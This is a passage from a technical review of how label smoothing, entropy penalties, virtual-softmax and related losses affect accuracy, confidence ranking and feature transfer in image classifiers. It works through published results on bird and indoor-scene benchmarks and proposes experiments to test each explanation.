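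The formula gives the direction of the harm but doesn't account well for its size. Plain cross-entropy lowers the top logit of the unreliable photograph with a force of 0.30 and raises that of the reliable one with a force of 0.05, a difference of 0.35. Label smoothing reduces this difference by a tenth, to 0.315 (calculated here), which seems small next to a near-tripling of confident mistakes. The ceiling that smoothing puts on confidence may add to the harm. Plain cross-entropy lets confidence on the easiest images rise far above 0.90, higher than on most mistakes, while smoothing holds it near 0.90, a level that a confident mistake can also reach.

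Xia and colleagues found direct evidence for the uneven push in test images. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed network's top logit was higher on average when the prediction was wrong. In the plain network, right and wrong predictions had similar top logits.

This points to a repair, because the top logit still contains information about mistakes that the softmax discards. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. Logit normalisation, a method from earlier work, does not. It subtracts the mean logit, then divides the highest logit by the overall size of the logit vector:

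score = z_max / (Σ |z_k|^p)^(1/p)

One picks the exponent p on a validation set and ranks images by this score instead of by confidence. Xia and colleagues prove that, for positive logits, raising all of them by the same amount lowers the score. For example, logits of 3, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 13, 12 and 11 (0.665), but with p = 2 their scores are 0.80 and 0.62 (calculated here without subtracting the mean). So among predictions with equal confidence, those with higher logits rank lower, and under label smoothing these are more often wrong.

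Subtracting the mean would cancel a shift that was exactly the same for every class, so the theorem does not fully explain the effect. Xia and colleagues note that a few large logits dominate both the confidence and the score, and that the effect appears in practice.

Logit normalisation removed most of the damage that label smoothing did to the confidence ranking and made almost no difference to plain networks. A user can therefore keep the small accuracy gain from smoothing and still have a sound ranking. The normalised score isn't a probability, however, so anyone who also needs calibrated confidence has to obtain it separately. Temperature scaling does not replace logit normalisation, because it corrects the general level of confidence and cannot recover the constant that the softmax discards.

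The entropy penalty's gradient depends only on the prediction, so two images with identical logits get identical pushes, whether the top class is right or wrong. The argument about uneven pushes therefore does not apply to this penalty, which gives some reason to expect less harm to the ranking, even from a network whose average confidence on CUB is around 10%. Xia and colleagues tested neither the entropy penalty nor virtual-softmax.

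## Why a penalty can do worse than plain cross-entropy

In the comparison on networks trained from scratch, top-1 error rose only for DenseNet-121. On MIT67, virtual-softmax clearly raised that network's error, the entropy penalty probably did, and label smoothing made no detectable difference. Researchers have several explanations for how a penalty can reduce accuracy, but they tested them on other networks and datasets, so the evidence below is indirect.

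### The ideal solutions rank the classes alike

In theory, none of the penalties should change which class comes first on a training image. Zhang and Sabuncu showed that the entropy penalty's ideal prediction has the same form as label smoothing's, with a high probability for the labelled class and equal shares for all the others. Every β therefore has a matching ε that gives the same ideal prediction. For β = 1, the matching ε is 0.71 on MIT67 and 0.76 on CUB (calculated here). Zhang and Sabuncu attribute any practical difference between the two methods to training details, such as early stopping, or to the network's limited capacity. Virtual-softmax has its lowest loss when an image's features point exactly along its class vector, which also puts the labelled class first.

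Plain cross-entropy leads towards a similar arrangement, called neural collapse. If training continues long after a network has fitted its training images, the features of each class can shrink to a single point, with the points for different classes spread evenly apart. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how close networks come to this. Their index of class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within a class to the average over all images, so full collapse would give 1. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses. The index was 0.349 for plain cross-entropy, 0.420 for label smoothing and 0.845 for squared error.

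Real networks therefore stop well short of collapse, and the loss affects how close they get, though closer is not always better. Squared error had by far the highest separation, but its top-1 error of 22.8% was barely below the 23.0% of plain cross-entropy (converted from accuracies).

A penalty can raise the error by leaving the classifier with a worse fit to the training images at the end of training, or by producing a fit that works less well on new images.

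### A penalty of the wrong strength

With β = 1, the entropy penalty's ideal confidence on MIT67 is about 0.3. This still leaves the labelled class far ahead of every other class, but the penalty can slow its separation from close rivals during training. Suppose a photograph of a bookstore has a logit of 4 for bookstore, 3.5 for library and 0 for each of the other 65 kinds of scene. Plain cross-entropy widens the lead of bookstore over library with a force of 0.86. The force is 0.76 with label smoothing at ε = 0.1, 0.82 with the entropy penalty at β = 0.1, and 0.50 with the entropy penalty at β = 1 (calculated here). At β = 1, the bookstore logit hardly moves, and the lead grows only because the library logit falls. After a fixed number of epochs, a strongly penalised network may have more such pairs close together, and a small difference in a test image can then reverse their order.

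The best evidence that a penalty's strength matters comes from a related method, the logit penalty, which adds the sum of the squared logits to the loss. Kornblith and colleagues tuned the settings of each loss on 50,046 held-out ImageNet photographs. The logit penalty then cut ResNet-50's error from 23.0% to 22.3%, and seven of the eight alternatives, all except squared error, beat plain cross-entropy by a statistically significant margin. Zhou and colleagues tested the same penalty on the same kind of network as a baseline for MaxSup. It raised accuracy by 0.32 percentage points in a 200-epoch recipe and lowered it by 2.23 in a 90-epoch one (differences calculated here). The drop may be overstated because the plain baselines in the two recipes may not be separate runs. They differ by at most 0.04 points on all four networks tested and have identical standard deviations.

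Beck and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the penalty's strength matters much for accuracy. In their two-class linear model, a stronger penalty mostly changes the length of the weight vector, and only its direction affects accuracy. For Gaussian data, they prove that the best direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, whatever the penalty's strength. This discriminant separates the class means as widely as possible relative to the spread within each class. On data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, the direction changed sharply when they introduced the penalty, then changed little as they made it stronger.

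The proof requires a convex penalty. Label smoothing is convex in the logits, but the entropy penalty is not, because KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln K and a non-constant convex function would grow without bound. The theory therefore gives less reason to be confident about β than about ε. Zhou and colleagues raised MaxSup's weight by 0.1 over the course of training, from a starting value of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet stayed between 22.35% and 22.57% (converted from accuracies), which fits the theory.

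Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* that the right strength depends partly on mistakes in the labels. If the training labels contain random errors and the test labels are clean, their theory sets the best target for the labelled class equal to the fraction of training labels that are correct, whatever the number of classes. With 5% wrong labels, the target is 0.95. If the test labels contain the same kind of mistakes, the target drops to about 0.90 on both CUB and MIT67 (calculated here). With clean test labels, the ideal confidence of 0.30 that β = 1 gives on MIT67 would suit a training set with 70% wrong labels.

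This theory does not explain a loss of accuracy, though, because it concerns minimising the test loss, not the error. It also assumes that the training set is large enough for the loss on correctly relabelled training images to approximate the loss on new ones. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues used at least 10,000 images, about twice as many as in the CUB or MIT67 training set.

The entropy penalty may have done poorly on MIT67 because its strength, β, was badly chosen, but Yun and colleagues do not report the value they used. Virtual-softmax has no strength setting, so any problem there lies in its fixed form. One could test both by training DenseNet-121 on MIT67 at a range of strengths and choosing among them on held-out training images. For virtual-softmax, this would mean multiplying the extra term exp(s) in the denominator by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 gives plain cross-entropy. If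 some intermediate weight beats plain cross-entropy, the strength of the penalty caused the original loss of accuracy. If the error rises steadily as the weight increases from 0, the penalty itself is unsuitable there. Training with label smoothing at the matching ε would then show whether two losses with the same ideal prediction do equally badly.

### Label smoothing on misclassified images

Label smoothing lowers the labelled class's logit even when the network ranks another class higher. Zhou and colleagues isolate this behaviour by splitting the penalty ε(z_y − z̄) into two sums:

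(ε/K) Σ (z_y − z_m), over the classes m with lower logits than the labelled class

(ε/K) Σ (z_y − z_n), over the classes n with higher logits

They call these the regularisation and error-amplification terms. The regularisation term is positive and penalises the labelled class's lead over the classes below it. The error-amplification term is zero when the network classifies the image correctly. Otherwise it is negative, and it reduces the loss more as the labelled class drops further behind the classes above it. For an image of a wren with logits of 10 for sparrow, 5 for wren and 0 for gull, the terms are +0.167 and −0.167 at ε = 0.1 (calculated here).

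Zhou and colleagues tested each term alone by training DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet. M and N are the numbers of classes below and above the labelled class. The top-1 errors are converted from accuracies.

| Added to plain cross-entropy | Weight on each logit gap | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 25.79 |
| Label smoothing | ε/K | 24.09 |
| Regularising term alone | ε/M | 24.02 |
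| Amplifying term alone | ε/N | 26.37 |
| MaxSup | ε/K, measured from the highest logit | 23.88 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that all of label smoothing's benefit comes from the regularising term and that the amplifying term does damage. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the terms' weights change between rows. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, if one class outranks the label, the amplifying term has a weight of 0.1 on the gap between them when tested alone, but only 0.0001 within label smoothing. The regularising term's weight hardly changes on such an image, because M is close to K. The 26.37% therefore shows that a greatly strengthened amplifying term is harmful. Removing the term from label smoothing improved the error by only 0.07 points, or 35 of the 50,000 test images. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.16 points that another table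 reports for repeated runs of this network with label smoothing.

The split also does not isolate the worrying downward push on the labelled logit. On a CUB photograph with one wrong species ranked above the right one, label smoothing at ε = 0.1 pushes the labelled logit down with a force of 0.0995. Of this, 0.099 comes from the regularising term and 0.0005 from the amplifying term (calculated here). A network trained with only the regularising term would therefore have nearly the same problem.

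Label smoothing weakens the correction on a misclassified image by at most a fifth and never reverses it (derived here). The full gradient raises the labelled logit whenever the labelled class's probability is below the smoothed target of about 0.90, and on a misclassified image that probability is at most 0.5. Plain cross-entropy therefore raises the logit with a force of at least 0.5, and smoothing subtracts at most 0.1. For the misclassified wren, the upward force is 0.993 under plain cross-entropy, 0.927 under label smoothing and 1.027 under MaxSup (calculated here).

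On a correctly classified image, MaxSup has the same gradient as label smoothing. On a misclassified one, it lowers the logit of the wrong top class and slightly raises that of the labelled class. The next table shows how much this helps, with top-1 errors converted from accuracies. The "frozen" rows come from linear classifiers fitted to fixed ImageNet features.

| Test | Plain cross-entropy | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
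|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.59 | 23.09 | 22.31 |
| CUB | 19.12 | 18.04 | 17.47 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.73 | 8.36 | 7.75 |
| CUB, frozen | 29.79 | 35.50 | 32.71 |
| Flowers, frozen | 9.04 | 15.16 | 11.16 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen, narrow search | 18.6 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen, wide search | 8.26 | 9.86 | 9.00 |

MaxSup beats label smoothing in every row of the table. Its lead on CUB is 0.57 points, or about 33 test images (calculated here), with no spread reported over repeated runs. With frozen features, it recovers about half of what label smoothing loses on CUB. The paper's main text highlights a CIFAR-10 result in which label smoothing loses 6.8 points and MaxSup almost nothing, but that result comes from a narrow search over the linear classifier's regularisation strength. A wider search reduces label smoothing's loss to 1.6 points, so most of the gap came from a poorly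 fitted classifier.

One result does suggest that misclassified images matter. The average cosine distance between the features of ImageNet validation images of the same class was 0.331 under plain cross-entropy, 0.254 under label smoothing and 0.300 under MaxSup. Since label smoothing and MaxSup treat correctly classified images alike, the difference between them must come from the misclassified ones.

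This mechanism cannot explain the main losses on MIT67. The entropy penalty lowers the predicted class's logit whatever the label, which helps on a misclassified image, yet it probably raised DenseNet-121's error more than label smoothing did. Misclassified images may also be rare late in training, because a deep network can largely memorise a set of 5,360 photographs. A cleaner ablation would remove the amplifying term and keep the weight of ε/K on the remaining logit gaps. Training DenseNet-121 on MIT67 with MaxSup would test the broader idea. If label smoothing fails there because of misclassified images, MaxSup should succeed, and its advantage over label smoothing should grow with the share of training images the network misclassifies.

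### Erased similarities between classes

Label smoothing sets the same target for every wrong class, however much it resembles the right one. Müller and colleagues studied its effect on the features of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. Without smoothing, the images formed broad clusters with a gradual transition between poodles and fish, so one could measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing "virtually erased" this information.

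They also used 600 photographs of aeroplanes and dogs to estimate how much information the gap between two logits carries about which training image produced it. Late in training, the estimate was lower with label smoothing than without it, and close to ln 2, the value it would have if the gap carried information only about the image's class.

The lost information matters in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher network's predictions. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%.

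Müller and colleagues state that the erasure does not hurt generalisation, and the teacher's error supports them. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduces the tight clusters with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but reports that the centres of two similar classes also move further apart. This makes their images easier to tell apart, which could be an advantage on look-alike birds.

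Kornblith and colleagues explain how the same change can help on one task and hurt on another. They trained networks on ImageNet and then transferred them to other datasets, including Birdsnap (birds), SUN397 (scenes) and Oxford-IIIT Pets. Of their losses, cosine softmax is the closest to virtual-softmax. It computes logits from angles alone and divides them by a temperature. The table gives top-1 errors, converted from accuracies.

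| Loss on ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds, frozen | Scenes, frozen | Pets, frozen | Birds, fine-tuned | Scenes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 23.0 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 8.0 | 23.8 | 36.6 |
| Label smoothing | 22.4 | 46.4 | 38.4 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 36.4 |
| Cosine softmax | 22.1 | 54.6 | 45.0 | 8.9 | 24.4 | 43.1 |

Label smoothing made birds and scenes harder to classify from frozen features, but pets easier. Of the 37 breeds in the pet collection, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Features with high class separation suit the classes the network trained on better than they suit others. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by refitting the last layer on 40,000 ImageNet images, where losses with greater separation did better and plain cross-entropy did worst.

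The effect of label smoothing almost disappeared after full fine-tuning. The choice of loss had changed only the last few layers of the networks, and fine-tuning changes those layers a lot anyway.

This evidence makes erasure a poor explanation for the MIT67 results. Training and test images in MIT67 come from the same 67 classes, and tighter clusters usually help in that case.

Zhang and Sabuncu devised Beta smoothing, which smooths labels more for images on which the network is less confident. It treats all wrong classes equally, so its targets contain no information about which classes are similar. It still beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one of their comparisons, and on a bird dataset it came close to self-distillation, whose targets do contain such information. Assigning the amounts of smoothing at random worked much less well. For birds, then, ignoring how hard each image is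 may be a bigger weakness of ordinary label smoothing than ignoring which classes the image resembles.

Discarding some of the erased information may also help. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) analyses label smoothing as a way to keep the information needed to predict the label while discarding as much other information about the input as possible. Kudo proves that label smoothing can reach the best trade-offs between these aims on the training set if the network is flexible enough and no input has two different labels. Changing ε changes how much the network discards. The entropy penalty differs from the variational information bottleneck, a standard loss for this purpose, only in the order of a logarithm and an average.

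In Kudo's experiments, label smoothing made networks less sensitive to factors unrelated to the label, and to redundant factors, which add nothing once another factor is known. The background of an animal photograph is typically redundant. Cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand, but the ground adds nothing once the animal's shape is known. Discarding the background should therefore help a network classify birds. Indoor scenes have less background to discard, because the network has to classify the surroundings themselves. This contrast is a guess about the two benchmarks, which Kudo did not test. The guarantee also fails when the same input can have different labels, and some rooms could reasonably belong to two categories.

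A direct test of whether smoothing does harm by erasing similarity between classes would keep ε fixed and change only which wrong classes receive the smoothed weight. One network could spread the weight over classes similar to the labelled one, another over the same number of randomly chosen wrong classes, and a third over all the wrong classes. If erasing similarity lowers accuracy, the first network should be the most accurate, with a larger lead on the dataset where uniform smoothing does worst. The strength of the smoothing could not explain such a difference, because the labelled class would have the same target in all three networks.

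### One direction for every image of a class

A different possible weakness of virtual-softmax is that its loss is lowest when the feature vectors of all images in a class point in exactly the same direction. This may suit a bird species, whose members share markings and proportions, better than a category such as bookstore, whose photographs have little in common beyond books. No published experiment tests this hypothesis.

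Virtual softmax pushes unusual images strongly towards their class vector. Suppose all the wrong-class vectors in MIT67 are at right angles to an image's features, and the logits are scaled to minimise the loss at that image's angle. The virtual-softmax loss is then about 0.9 for an image 18° from its class vector and 2.0 for one 46° away (calculated here). A network can lower the loss on unusual images by finding something they share with the rest of the class. If they share too little, it can memorise them one by one, which turns the training features towards the class vector but doesn't help it classify new images.

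As expected, virtual-softmax with DenseNet-121 lowered the error on CUB and Stanford Dogs, and raised it on MIT67, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose classes cover a wider range of appearances. Results for cosine softmax partly support the hypothesis. After fine-tuning, networks pre-trained with it did 6.5 points worse than plain ones on scenes, but only 0.6 points worse on birds. With frozen features, however, the drop was larger on birds than on scenes, which counts against the hypothesis. Kornblith and colleagues also tested a loss that fixes the length of the logit vector but does not normalise the features or class vectors. After fine-tuning, networks pre-trained with this loss did 5.1 points worse than plain ones on scenes and 0.2 points worse on birds (calculated here). The cause may therefore be the scale of the logits, not the angles.

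AdaCos is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it also trains on angles but lowered DenseNet-121's error on MIT67. However, it has no virtual class, so its loss can become very small before the angle reaches zero.

If virtual-softmax simply damaged the features for indoor scenes, it should lower recall at 1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in feature space has the same class. Yun and colleagues report this for ResNet-18, in per cent (higher is better).

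| Loss | CUB | MIT67 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 33.92 ± 1.70 | 31.42 ± 1.00 |
| Label smoothing | 41.59 ± 0.94 | 35.15 ± 1.54 |
| Maximum-entropy penalty | 48.66 ± 2.10 | 38.06 ± 3.32 |
| Virtual-softmax | 55.56 ± 0.74 | 44.20 ± 0.90 |

All three methods raised recall on both benchmarks and on the other three datasets, which is strong evidence that they do not generally harm features. On MIT67, even the smallest gain is more than three standard errors (calculated here).

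With virtual-softmax, higher recall came with a much smaller improvement in classification on MIT67 than on CUB. On CUB, recall rose by 21.64 points and top-1 error fell by 10.97, about half as much. On MIT67, recall rose by 12.78 points and error fell by only 1.89, about a seventh as much (calculated here). Part of the rise in recall may be superficial, because Yun and colleagues measured Euclidean distance, which depends on the length of the feature vectors as well as their direction. A loss that makes these lengths more uniform can raise recall without making any image easier to classify.

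There are no recall figures for DenseNet-121, the network that did worse. If virtual-softmax raised recall on MIT67 with this network too, while raising the error, the problem would lie mainly in the last layer and not in the features.

One way to test the hypothesis is to give each class several vectors and let each image align with the nearest one. Images of bookstores could then form several clusters. If this removed the drop in accuracy on MIT67 and made little difference on CUB, a single direction per class was the problem. Comparing the errors for individual classes would take less compute. If the hypothesis is right, virtual-softmax should do more harm to scenes such as bookstores than to those with a common layout, such as corridors. There is no reason to expect that difference if the problem was a badly chosen strength.

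### Architecture, and how it interacts with the data

The dataset alone cannot fully explain why a penalty helps or hurts, because virtual-softmax helped ResNet-18 but hurt DenseNet-121 on the same indoor photographs. Similarly, Müller and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 a 56-layer ResNet became more accurate as they raised ε, up to 0.6, while AlexNet, an older and simpler network, became slightly less accurate.

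The logit penalty gives a clearer example. These are the top-1 errors on ImageNet from Zhou and colleagues' 200-epoch recipe, converted from accuracies:

| Network | Plain cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 28.60 | 28.39 | 28.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.91 | 30.46 | 31.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.59 | 23.09 | 23.27 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.04 | 22.63 | 22.80 |

The logit penalty hurt the two small networks and helped the two large ones, using the same images and training recipe. The differences for ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 are several times the standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.18 points.

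This is the opposite of the result on MIT67, where the shallow network gained and the deep one lost. Depth alone therefore does not predict which network benefits. Size does not either, since DenseNet-121 has fewer weights than ResNet-18 despite being much deeper. DenseNet layers also pass their outputs to all later layers in the same block, so the final features combine the outputs of many layers. This may change how a penalty on the last layer affects the rest of the network, but nobody has shown that it causes the losses.

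A simpler possibility is that DenseNet-121 needed less regularisation. Its error on MIT67 with plain cross-entropy was about three points lower than ResNet-18's, and an extra regulariser can hurt when there is little overfitting to remove. CS-KD, for example, lowered error on MIT67 but raised it under Kim and colleagues' more strongly regularised recipe. However, DenseNet-121 also had a lower error than ResNet-18 with plain cross-entropy on CUB, where all three penalties still helped.

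Scarce data does not explain MIT67's result either. CUB has about 30 training images per class and MIT67 has 80, yet CUB gains the most from a penalty. In theory, too, scarcity should favour a penalty. In Beck and colleagues' linear model, if all the noise is unrelated to the difference between the classes, a penalty halves the number of training examples needed to generalise, from two per feature to one. Having more images per class would explain why MIT67 gains less than CUB, but not why a penalty makes it worse. Nor would it explain why Stanford Dogs, with 100 training images per breed, gained more than MIT67 with both networks and all three penalties.

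Yun and colleagues built a dataset that would help to separate these factors. It combines the birds, dogs and indoor scenes into 387 classes with 30 training images each. They used it only to compare CS-KD with plain cross-entropy. Training both networks on it with the three penalties would hold the number of classes and the number of images per class constant. If the penalties still did worse than cross-entropy on indoor scenes with DenseNet-121 but better on birds, neither β's dependence on K nor scarce data could be the reason. Repeating the runs with several levels of weight decay would show whether the penalty hurts only when the network already has enough regularisation.

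Beck and colleagues' model may help explain why a penalty's effect could depend on the architecture and dataset together. It divides the noise in the features into a part along the line between two class means and a part perpendicular to that line. With a penalty, the best accuracy does not depend on the amount of perpendicular noise, and the penalty beats the plain loss only for some combinations of the two kinds of noise. Because the network produces the features, the same photographs could give a helpful combination in ResNet-18 and an unhelpful one in DenseNet-121. Beck and colleagues measured both kinds of noise for photographs of planes and cats in a ResNet-18. The same measurement on plain ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks, for pairs of classes from CUB and MIT67, would show whether the noise differs in the one combination of network and dataset where virtual-softmax clearly failed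 on these two benchmarks.
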